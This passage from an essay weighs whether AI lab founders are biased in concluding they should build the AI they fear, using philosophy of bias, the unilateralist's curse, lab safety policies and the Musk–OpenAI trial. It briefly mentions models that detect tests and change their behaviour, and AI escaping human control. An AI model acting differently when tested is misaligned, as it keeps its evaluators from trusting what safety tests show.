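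A pilot who suspects hypoxia needs an oxygen detector, which works however confused she is, because she could make the same mistake again if she redid her fuel calculation. A founder who rereads her own arguments has the same problem. Some techniques that psychologists recommend may even backfire. People who try to think of many reasons why they might be wrong can end up more confident that they were right, which is a reason for caution about listing weaknesses, even though doing so helped students to settle lawsuits.

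Ballantyne suggests learning from institutions in which people who may be biased step aside, such as journals whose editors let someone else decide on a friend's paper. A founder would have to leave her company to step aside from the question of whether it should exist. But she could let people with no stake decide particular questions, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. Ballantyne admits he isn't sure how stepping aside would work for beliefs in general, and that biased people can't always be trusted to judge when they should do it.

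In *Irrelevant Influences*, the philosopher Katia Vavova (2016) asks when learning that something irrelevant influenced a belief should make someone less sure of it. The paper begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between two kinds of truth, while Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. He suspected that he accepted it because he had gone to Oxford, and found this disturbing.

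Vavova uses an imagined experiment to show why it doesn't help to reply that Cohen either had good reasons for his belief or didn't, and that if he did, he was simply lucky to have gone to the right university. You read some data about pet therapy for elderly patients and conclude that it works well. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden visual cues to make half of the participants misread the data, and that they can't tell you which half you were in. It would be absurd to reply that pet therapy does work, that you believe it works, and that you were therefore lucky enough to be in the half that wasn't misled.

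Her rule is that if you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you should revise your confidence accordingly, as far as you can. "Independent" means setting aside both the disputed belief and your arguments for it. A founder who says "how fortunate that what I wanted to do was also the best thing to do" is making the same reply as the person in the pet therapy experiment. The founder has some independent reason for doubt, because people who were randomly assigned a side in the experiments shifted their conclusions towards it. Unlike Cohen, the founder also knows which way to correct, since a stake in a company seldom makes people too pessimistic about it.

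Some people can pass this test. Cohen could not, because he thought Harvard and Oxford trained philosophers equally well and so had no independent reason to think the mistake was Harvard's. If he had known that Harvard's professors were very charismatic and Oxford's were dull, he could reasonably have suspected that charisma, rather than argument, had persuaded the Harvard students. A founder might have an independent reason if she had published the same view before she had any stake in it.

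Vavova doesn't say how much to revise one's credence. The amount depends on how strong the evidence of influence is and how large the influence probably was. She compares the question to charity, where people can know that they ought to give without knowing how much.

### Does self-distrust end in scepticism?

Upbringing, friends and teachers influence everybody's beliefs, so a rule against influenced beliefs might leave nobody with any beliefs. A deeper problem is that people can judge their own reasoning only by using it, as Mugg and Khalidi observe in *The bias paradox*.

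Vavova answers that this result would come from a stricter rule than hers, one that requires people to revise a belief whenever they lack independent reason to think they are right. Nobody could satisfy that rule for their most basic beliefs, because setting aside everything that depends on those beliefs would leave them nothing to judge with. Her own rule applies only when there is positive evidence of a mistake.

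She illustrates the difference with two conversations over coffee. In one, a friend remarks that you might both be brains in vats, stimulated to experience drinking coffee. In the other, the friend confesses that they tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, and won't tell you how it landed. The first remark raises a possibility you could always have thought of, while the second gives you reason to assign it a 50% chance. A founder can reasonably ignore being told that "everyone is biased", which is like the first remark. Telling her how people with a stake like hers have behaved is more like the second.

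Much of the evidence founders face probably falls between the two. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls such situations gray cases, in which learning about an influence causes worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. The influence is instead a reason to look into the question further. A founder in this position could keep her opinion for now and ask people who don't share it to look for her mistakes.

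Kelly gives the sceptic a bolder reply in *Bias, Knowledge, Skepticism, and Disagreement* (2024), his summary of part of his book. He argues that biased people sometimes know things even when their bias guarantees that they would have believed them anyway. For example, a mother who would believe her son innocent whatever the evidence could well know that he is innocent if she was having dinner with him at the time of the crime. The police should give no weight to her belief, since she would hold it even if he were guilty, but they should find out whether anyone else saw the two of them at the restaurant.

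The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that being reliable is enough for knowledge. In the reviewer's example, a man called Truenorth has inherited an accurate inner compass but has no evidence that he has one. Blindfolded and spun around at a party, he points north ten times out of ten, and nobody tells him the results. The reviewer thinks he doesn't know that he is pointing north, because to him it is like guessing. The example is meant to counter Kelly's view that an unbiased person is better placed to resist sceptical pressure than a biased one. If the reviewer is right, a clear-sighted founder with no evidence that she is clear-sighted has no better reason to be confident than one who is fooling herself.

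Giving up the belief isn't necessarily neutral either. Kelly accepts in *Bias Defended* (2024) that people can be biased in suspending judgement. A tobacco company's scientist who could never decide whether smoking caused cancer would have served his employer's interests. Similarly, a founder who says that nobody can know whether her company makes the world safer, and keeps building it, has still decided the practical question in her own favour.

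### Bias or inside knowledge?

Oliver might also reply that people who work in opera believe in it more than others do because they know more about it. If 80% of opera insiders but only 2% of outsiders thought opera was the best way to improve human welfare, both his explanation and Eleanor's would fit these figures. Lewis suggests some evidence that could help tell the two explanations apart.

The order in which people came across the ideas can be evidence of bias. Some people come to the opera first and think about human welfare later, while others do the reverse. Once both groups know the same things, inside knowledge should lead them to similar conclusions. If those who met the opera first are much more likely to agree with Oliver, at least one group is biased. But nobody assigned the order at random, and people who seek out the opera early may differ in many ways from people who start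 with welfare.

A second kind of evidence is migration between beliefs. If the people who reason best tend to move from funding the opera to funding malaria charities, and few move back, this counts against the opera. But such a pattern can easily mislead. Lewis had the tentative impression that more effective altruists moved from global poverty to the far future than the other way, and that those who worked on the far future were generally better informed and cleverer. Both patterns could appear even if the arguments for the far future were worse. Global poverty was much better known, so people who might find either cause convincing nearly always met it first, which left few who could move from the far future to poverty. People who had heard of the less familiar cause would also tend to be better informed.

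Lewis also suggests looking at the insiders' track record. If they know more, they should do better than outsiders on related questions, for example by anticipating changes in expert opinion. These questions need to be close to the one in dispute. An AI researcher who correctly predicted years ahead what larger models would be able to do has shown that she understands the technology. Her success is much weaker evidence that she can judge whether rivals will copy her company's safety practices, or whether its products will speed up a race. She could start to build a record on those questions by publishing forecasts that outsiders can score, such as which rivals will adopt a particular safety test and by what date.

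## Why do critics distrust the decision to build dangerous AI in order to make it safe?

The founders of five frontier labs have each said that AI could be catastrophic and that they should be among the people building it. Critics suspect that the founders reached the conclusion they already wanted, as Oliver did when he argued that donating to the opera was also the best way to improve human welfare, but with far more at stake.

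Shane Legg told an interviewer in 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders got it to promise an ethics board. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that campaigning for safety would not be enough and that, to be effective, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

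Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites former employees who say the group left mainly because OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Some also say that Altman and Dario Amodei had personal conflicts. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking all labs to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months, and registered his own lab, xAI, the same month. When he presented xAI in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a plan to advance AI "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

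The warnings were probably sincere. Legg and Altman gave theirs before they had a product to sell. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists four of Anthropic's founders as signatories. Altman, Legg and Sutskever also signed.

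Most of the labs were also founded in reaction to earlier ones. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, Anthropic's founders and Sutskever had left OpenAI, and Musk had quarrelled with it. So each attempt to make the AI race safer added another competitor.

Founders differ in whether they saw AI's dangers before or after they started working on it. Altman was running an investment firm, not building AI, when he gave his warning in 2015. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls that he joined the field in 2014 to speed up medical research, then saw the dangers and faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided to stay, like the researcher who learns that her work is dangerous and concludes that she should carry on. But unlike the people Lewis criticised, he changed his plans. He was working on AI's risks by 2016, and he later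 left a senior job partly because of them.

### The critique in steps

Critics seldom write the argument out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. The founders believe that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity.
2. They conclude that the best response is to build advanced AI themselves.
3. Building it also gives them work they enjoy, prestige, power and a great deal of money.
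4. The plan that is best for safety would rarely also be the best for all of those.
5. People with a stake in a conclusion tend to drift towards it without noticing.
6. So the founders' belief in their plan is weak evidence that the plan is good.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing essays by technology executives, writes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". That is too strong, because they would align whenever customers preferred the safer product. Karpf makes a better argument about Amodei's conduct, noting that he was very worried about the pace of AI but not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

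### The case for building

Anthropic gave the fullest version of the labs' argument in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023). The company expected rapid progress and said nobody knew how to make very powerful systems reliably safe. It thought many of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers would need such systems to study them. Some safety methods, such as having a model criticise its own answers, also work only on large models.

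Anthropic admitted that alignment might be easy, hard or practically impossible. If it looked impossible, the company said, its job would be to gather the evidence and warn others so they could stop AI development in time. A founder can therefore defend the plan without being optimistic about it.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has sought what Amodei calls a middle way, succeeding commercially while building carefully, so that AI companies compete on safety in a race to the top. A successful lab also has a say in policy that a university department lacks.

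The argument is strongest if dangerous AI is coming whatever the founder does. In that case, she can only decide whether someone who worries about the danger runs one of the leading companies. That would be a good reason to found a lab even if she would rather nobody built the technology.

### Do safety researchers need to own the frontier?

Researchers need a model that can detect tests to study whether detecting one changes its behavior. This part of the labs' argument is hard to deny and has become easier to defend as models have improved.

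But the researcher needs access to the model, and someone else could own it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists "embedded evaluators with employee-like access" among Amodei's proposals, which now include having outsiders work inside the labs. If this worked, many people could study the newest models without founding a company. Still, a lab can withdraw an outsider's access, and outsiders can't decide how the next model is trained. Anyone who wants to change the training probably has to work for a lab or run one.

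The research argument also supports a more modest strategy than leading the field. A lab that stayed a year behind its rivals would have plenty of alarming behaviour to study. Anthropic did something like this in 2022, when it kept the first version of Claude, its AI model, for research instead of releasing it. But training large models costs billions of dollars, investors expect a return, and customers want a product as good as the competition's. So a lab that starts out needing large models for research may end up racing its rivals for customers to pay for them.

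Other critics doubt that experiments on today's models would help much. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive a failure with an AI much cleverer than humans. Methods that work on weaker systems would therefore have to work the first time on a far stronger one. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a careful lab is hardly safer than a careless one, and its founders gain nothing by building such an AI first.

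Amodei answers that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something seems wrong. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says the disagreement is about how hard the problem is. Anthropic's approach could succeed if the problem mainly takes good engineering and people who care, but if it takes much more, things look grim for everyone.

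Different estimates of the risks could explain the labs' strategy without any bias. One safety researcher guessed in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders put the risk of AI pursuing its own aims about five times lower than he did, and the danger from totalitarian governments about twice as high. Anyone with those views would want a careful American company to lead AI development. But the views also suit people who run such a company, and we can't tell from the guess whether their beliefs led to the strategy or followed from it.

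### Would somebody else have built it?

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Inevitabilism, the belief that a technology will arrive whatever any one person does, is useful to anyone who wants to build the technology because it removes most of the blame for building it.

In *Galaxy brain resistance*, Buterin gives three answers to the argument that someone will build dangerous AI anyway. First, inevitabilists assume that anyone who leaves the market is instantly replaced. Some industries work that way, but a few people and companies make much of the progress in AI, so the field would slow down noticeably if one of them stopped. Second, a company that refuses to do something makes it easier for others to refuse, perhaps years later. Third, inevitabilists write as though a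 company could only continue or quit, when it could switch to building tools that keep people in control.

Buterin doubts that good answers to inevitabilism will change many minds, because he thinks people mostly adopt it after deciding for other reasons. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can profit from.

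The history of language models gives some support to Buterin's point about replacement. Several of Anthropic's future founders worked on GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Amodei wanted to train it on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay the release to gain time to make the model safe.

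DeepMind put more resources into language models after seeing GPT-3, but Google's leaders did not treat the technology as an emergency until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Hao found that investors in China and Silicon Valley also held back from spending on this scale until then. Four of Anthropic's seven founders had also helped write a January 2020 paper showing how predictably language models improve with more data and computing power.

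Some critics in the effective altruism movement therefore call Anthropic's founders moderate accelerationists. They argue that the founders justified speeding up AI by saying it would happen anyway, when their own work was a large part of why it happened so soon. One critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years. An Anthropic employee replied that many of the factual claims in this argument were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company.

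The charge is stronger against the work on GPT-3 than against the founding of Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT nearly two years after Amodei's group had left, and by then the method was public. Without GPT-3, scaling might have come a few years later, but it is much less plausible that nobody would have done it, since Google had already invented the transformer, the design behind these models. The claim that someone will build dangerous AI anyway has also become more accurate with time. If a founder stayed out today, several well-funded companies in at least two countries would carry on without her, whereas in 2015 there were very few. But today's race can't be used to justify the decisions that started it.

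In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. This newer proposal is hard to reconcile with strict inevitabilism, because if companies can slow down, the speed of AI has always been partly a choice. He could reply that powerful AI is certain to arrive eventually but its date isn't fixed, and that one company slowing down alone would achieve little. That position is reasonable, but it justifies building at the frontier only if the company uses its place there to get everyone to slow down.

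### Does a careful lab make its rivals more careful?

The best example of a race to the top began in September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The timing suggests imitation but doesn't prove it, because outside evaluators had been promoting the idea to all the labs, and the British government had asked companies for their safety policies before a summit in November 2023.

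More recent evidence is mixed. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose chair, Max Tegmark, has long warned about AI, grades companies on safety twice a year. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic came first in the latest round with a C+ (2.66) and led in five of the six categories. The company formerly called xAI got an F, as did DeepSeek and Mistral, and no company earned an A in any category.

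If a careful leader raised its rivals' standards, those rivals should be catching up with it. Some are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) now ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of broader testing, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The rankings also can't show how the other companies would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed, which is what Eleanor would need to know.

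The same report also describes competition having the opposite effect. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually abandoned their bans on military uses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Tegmark as saying, "Boy oh boy has that changed". Someone who thinks democracies need the best AI for their defence would not consider this a safety failure. But Anthropic's presence did not keep the other labs from dropping a restriction all four had once thought worthwhile.

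The institute's critics include Mistral, which objects that the grading penalises companies that publish their models for anyone to adapt. Tegmark has signed a statement against Anthropic, which makes the institute's high ranking of the company more believable, because a high grade would go against the wishes of an assessor who wanted Anthropic to look bad.

### A voice in policy

Amodei warned Congress in 2023 that AI could help people make biological weapons within two or three years. Politicians may well take such a warning more seriously from someone who sells AI than from an academic, because the seller has a reason to play down the danger. If a lab's success leads politicians to listen to its founders, and the founders ask for strict rules, that success does some good.

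Critics' trust depends a lot on which rules AI companies ask for. In October 2026 Mowshowitz examined a leaked draft of an AI bill from Anthropic. He found it stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. Karpf makes a similar complaint about Amodei's plan for independent monitoring. Amodei compares the monitors to banking regulators, but Karpf notes in his newsletter that banks obey regulators because the government can punish them.

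Amodei's call for a slowdown seems sincere because slower progress could cost his company sales. But a rule that binds everyone also protects whoever is ahead, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the proposal. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, perhaps because the danger is real, or perhaps because all three would like to spend less on the race. A proposal that froze Anthropic's models while letting rivals catch up would be much better evidence that Amodei is sincere.

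### The November 2026 statement

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

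In 2023, four of Anthropic's founders signed a warning about extinction from the same organisers. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, warning about any company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which comes close to restating the convergence critique. The first signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Soares. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

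The signatories include people who want AI developed as fast as possible and people who want to stop it. A group this mixed is less likely to share a single bias, but its members may object to different things. An accelerationist may resent Anthropic's support for regulation, while a campaigner for a pause thinks Anthropic regulates itself too little. Both can sign a sentence about amassing power, so their agreement is good evidence of widespread distrust but weaker evidence for any one complaint. A few signatories also work for rival companies or helped found them.

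Anthropic answered such critics the same month. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to start a race to the top by showing that AI developers could be careful and still succeed commercially, and that it remained true to that vision. At the opening of trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). Earlier, after a researcher resigned over safety in September, the company claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

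These answers and the signatories' charge can both be true. A company can have the strongest safeguards in an industry whose best grade is a C+ and still be unsafe. Mowshowitz had written a month earlier that a lab can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". The spokesperson also repeated the race-to-the-top theory without offering evidence that rivals had become safer, and outsiders can't take the company's word for that.

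### Ten able teams and no bias

Honest misjudgment, as well as self-interest, could lead people to found one unwise lab after another. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain how in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose several people can each do something that affects everyone, and each judges honestly whether it would do good. The one who acts will tend to be the one who most overestimates the benefits. Their examples include scientists who accidentally create a dangerous virus and must each decide whether to publish the discovery.

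Suppose that founding a lab is truly worth −1, on a scale where 0 is neutral. Ten able teams each estimate its worth, and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A team goes ahead if its estimate is above 0, which requires an error of more than +1. The probability of that is about 16%. The probability that at least one team goes ahead is

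1 − 0.841^10 ≈ 0.82

So there is an 82% chance that someone founds the harmful lab, even though each team is unbiased and would probably judge correctly. The teams that go ahead will also be quite confident. On average, they will estimate the lab's value at about +0.5, and they may see nothing wrong with their reasoning.

Self-interest makes this worse. If every team also overestimates by half a unit because its members would enjoy running a lab, the chances rise as follows.

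| Teams able to act | At least one acts, no bias | At least one acts, each leaning 0.5 towards yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 3 | 40% | 67% |
| 10 | 82% | 98% |

If only one team could found a harmful lab, bias roughly doubles the chance that it will. If ten teams could, at least one probably will whether or not they are biased, so the existence of a harmful lab is hardly any evidence that its founders were biased. The number of labs can't show whether the founders were biased or the labs were less harmful than critics think. Ten unbiased teams would found 1.6 harmful labs on average and ten biased teams 3.1, so five labs could suggest bias. But ten unbiased teams would also found five on average if a lab did neither good nor harm overall. Nobody knows how many teams could have founded a lab, either.

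The curse is also weaker than the model predicts. People who worry about AI read the same books and know each other, so their errors are not independent, and ten teams with similar errors behave more like two or three. The founders of the later labs were also reacting to the earlier ones.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position defer to the group more than their own judgement suggests. In the example, a majority vote among the ten teams would approve the lab only about twice in a thousand times. If voting isn't possible, each team could require a higher estimate before acting. Raising the threshold from 0 to about 1.1 cuts the chance that anyone goes ahead from 82% to 16%. If the lab were a good idea, with a true value of +1, at least one team would still almost certainly go ahead.

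A founder has a reason to hesitate even if she is sure she isn't biased. She should ask who else could have done what she is about to do, and why they didn't. Some may have lacked the money, but others may have thought it through and decided against it. Yudkowsky set up an institute in 2000 to build superhuman AI, then came to think this was too dangerous. Founding a lab attracts far more attention than deciding not to, so a founder will tend to hear too little from people who share her fears but reached the opposite conclusion.

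### "Best option" and "better than our absence"

The critique is most damaging to a founder's claim that building AI is the *best* thing she can do about its dangers, because the option she already wanted must then also be the best one for safety. She also often compares only a few options. Amodei's middle way lies between not building AI and building it too fast. He doesn't compare it there with spending the same years and talent on a campaign for a slowdown, a public research institute, or a lab that stays behind the frontier. A strategy can easily look better than it is when it is compared only with two bad options.

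Even so, discounting the founders' confidence gives no reason to think that some other option was better.

The weaker claim, that the world is safer with the lab than without it, is harder to attack because it doesn't require a double win. Carlsmith makes this kind of case for Anthropic in an essay he published when he left Open Philanthropy. He weighs the company's safety research, its example to rivals and its influence on policy against its role in speeding up the race, and judges that it probably does more good than harm. He still thinks the technology has a substantial chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

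Whether Carlsmith is right depends on quantities that nobody can measure. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without a careful lab. If the lab exists, it has a one in four chance of building the decisive system first, with a risk of only 10%. Otherwise a rival builds it, in more of a hurry because of the extra competition. If the hurry raises the rivals' risk to 22%, the overall risk is

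0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 22% = 19%

and the lab has helped. If the hurry raises it to 24%, the overall risk is 20.5%, and the lab has done harm. If rivals instead copy its precautions and their risk falls to 18%, the overall risk is 16%, and the lab has helped a great deal. An honest person could believe any of these three figures, and a founder who wants the answer to be yes has to shade one of them only slightly.

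The critique also gives Eleanor a reason not to let the founder supply the numbers. She can estimate them herself or ask people who have no stake in the answer.

A new lab can also reduce the risk from AI even when the labs together have increased it. Suppose that the risk would have been 10% if nobody had founded a lab for safety's sake, and that the first such lab raised it to 20% by starting a race. The next four each lower it by one point, bringing it to 16%. The last four founders are each right that their company makes the world safer, but the world would have been safer still without any of the five. The later labs help only because the first one started a race. Their founders could reasonably say that the race isn't their fault, but not that founding labs is a good way to make AI safe.

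The meaning of "our absence" also changes as a company grows. In 2021 the alternative to founding Anthropic was that seven researchers did something else. If Anthropic closed now, many of its more than 5,000 employees would probably go to its rivals, and the race would continue without its most careful competitor. Starting the company might therefore have been a mistake, and closing it now might be one too. That gives its leaders an honest reason to carry on, but the leaders of any large lab slightly more careful than the next one could give the same reason, however much harm the lab had done by growing.

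## What do private records and later decisions show about founders' motives?

Outsiders usually have to guess at founders' motives, but they have a little more evidence about OpenAI's. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now its president, kept a journal in 2017, when the founders were arguing about whether a charity could build the technology they wanted. Elon Musk's lawyers obtained the journal after he sued OpenAI, Brockman and Sam Altman, and questioned Brockman about it in federal court in Oakland in May 2026. Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, accused the other founders of betraying its charitable mission to enrich themselves.

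### Brockman's journal

By 2017 the founders thought that building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a very broad range of tasks at least as well as people, would cost more than donors would give. They discussed adding a for-profit company, which could sell shares to investors and give some to staff. Late that summer, while weighing the options, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

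He wanted both independence and wealth, and each gave him a reason to turn Musk down. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as writing that this was their only chance to "get out from Elon", and that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

Brockman testified that he had paid nothing for his stake in the for-profit company and that it was now worth close to $30 billion. According to Local News Matters, he explained that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, and Brockman conceded that he had not. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that when Molo asked about the fortune and the company's non-profit mission, Brockman answered, "Compensation was certainly secondary to the mission." He also pointed out that the non-profit's own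 stake was worth as much as $200 billion, which made it one of the richest charities in the world.

OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had picked out damaging lines, and it printed longer extracts from the notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which it published the day after the judge sent the case to trial. The complaint is fair for some passages. Musk's lawyers wrote that he insisted OpenAI remain essentially philanthropic, but in the full notes of the call he was asking how to turn the non-profit into something that was essentially philanthropic but also a company.

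In the best-known line from November 2017, Brockman wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a declared public purpose.) He was explaining why he shouldn't give that assurance. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reported that he had described his commitment to the non-profit as a lie, which goes further than his words.

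Other passages look bad even in context. In the same entry he wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that if they later created a for-profit company, Musk could correctly say they had not been honest with him. Roytburg reports that Brockman and Altman had just assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. OpenAI replies that nobody ever told Musk they had accepted his terms.

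OpenAI's post also leaves out the question about $1 billion, so it gives no context for the line that matters most for judging Brockman's motives. Both sides had hundreds of pages to choose from and picked extracts that favoured their own case.

### Weighing money and being swayed by it

The journal is good evidence that Brockman thought about getting rich while he was choosing a structure for OpenAI, because he wrote it for himself and had no reason to invent an embarrassing motive. But he could still have decided on other grounds, just as people who change jobs often consider the salary and then accept a lower one.

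His testimony that pay was secondary doesn't settle the matter either, because a secondary consideration can still decide a close choice. Suppose he gave the mission 90% of the weight and money 10%, and scored each structure out of 10 on both. If the non-profit scored 7 for the mission and 0 for money, while the for-profit scored 6 and 10, the for-profit would win by 6.4 to 6.3. He could then truthfully say that the mission came first, even though he would have chosen the non-profit if money had not counted.

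If he thought the non-profit could never raise enough, he would have scored it much lower on the mission, and the for-profit would have won even with money left out of the scoring. The notes partly support the view that the non-profit couldn't raise enough. The founders thought they might need up to $150 million for 2018 and eventually $10 billion. Musk, who complained that he had supplied 70% of the cash so far, told them the $10 billion figure would scare off other donors. Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to build safe and powerful AI.

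That is a good explanation for creating a company, but a weaker one for the size of Brockman's share. Investors need shares in return for their money, and a start-up may have to offer shares to recruit scarce researchers. Brockman already worked there and had said he believed in the mission.

In November 2017 he put a for-profit with a suitable control structure first among his preferences, a well-funded non-profit second, and quitting to do their own thing third. This counts in his favour, because someone who cared only about money would hardly have ranked a charity, in which he could own nothing, above starting something of his own.

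According to the notes, Altman also told Brockman and Ilya Sutskever that he cared most about what they would produce, and that if they weren't going to be happy with the non-profit, they should work out the for-profit. This made the founders' wishes an argument about the mission, since unhappy people do worse work. It is a version of the argument from personal fit and might be correct, but it lets anyone who is hard to replace turn a preference into a reason.

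A journal is also a poor way to detect motivated reasoning, because people seldom notice it in themselves. Brockman recorded only the considerations he was aware of, so even if he had never mentioned money, it might still have influenced him. A founder who bluntly asks himself what will make him a billionaire may be easier to correct than one who avoids the question.

The verdict doesn't settle what motivated OpenAI's founders. On 18 May, nine jurors found that Musk had sued after the three-year deadline. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that they did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its non-profit structure. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding, and Musk vowed to appeal. In January, the judge had written that the journal entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive", but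 she was deciding only whether the case needed a trial.

### What Musk wanted

The records from 2017 also reflect badly on Musk. The founders discussed a company in which he would have held a bare majority, and Brockman and Sutskever 11% each. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), he could have appointed four members of a twelve-person board, while the other three founders would have had one seat each. Musk told the jury that his majority would have shrunk quickly as new investors joined.

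OpenAI gives a harsher account, in which Musk demanded full control because he had suffered in the past from not having it. He said he needed a majority stake and that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. When the others refused, he proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman told the court much the same. These are the recollections of Musk's opponents in a lawsuit, but Musk did not deny that a majority stake had been discussed.

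Musk testified that he had wanted OpenAI to be a non-profit so that companies like Google would not be alone in controlling the future of AI. Wanting control himself was consistent with that if he thought he would be a safer owner than Google. However, neither his past experience nor the cost of a city on Mars bears on who would be safest. In the notes of a call that September, he also says that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". He was evidently thinking about how the change would look, though he may have meant only that the public needed to trust OpenAI.

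Under cross-examination, Musk agreed that running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk" and that his own company, xAI, has that risk too. He said he objected only to turning a charity into a business. That objection is reasonable, but his testimony makes it harder for him to present xAI as the safer way to build AI.

### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic's promises and actions over the years are better evidence of its founders' motives. Lewis's sign of poor propagation, in which the reasons change but the plan doesn't, applies here.

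Anthropic was founded on the premise that safety research needs the most capable models. For a while, people close to the company understood that it would not push the frontier forward. At least one early investor believed this was a policy, though some employees later said it had been a strategic priority. Anthropic has since released models that lead the field.

The Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set a different limit. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it lists what it thinks every developer should do to keep the risks low, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic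 argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, similarly told TIME that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop while its competitors raced on.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in some situations, which it sets out in an appendix.

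| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a clear lead in highly capable models | To have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every close competitor has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them | Yes, until it does |
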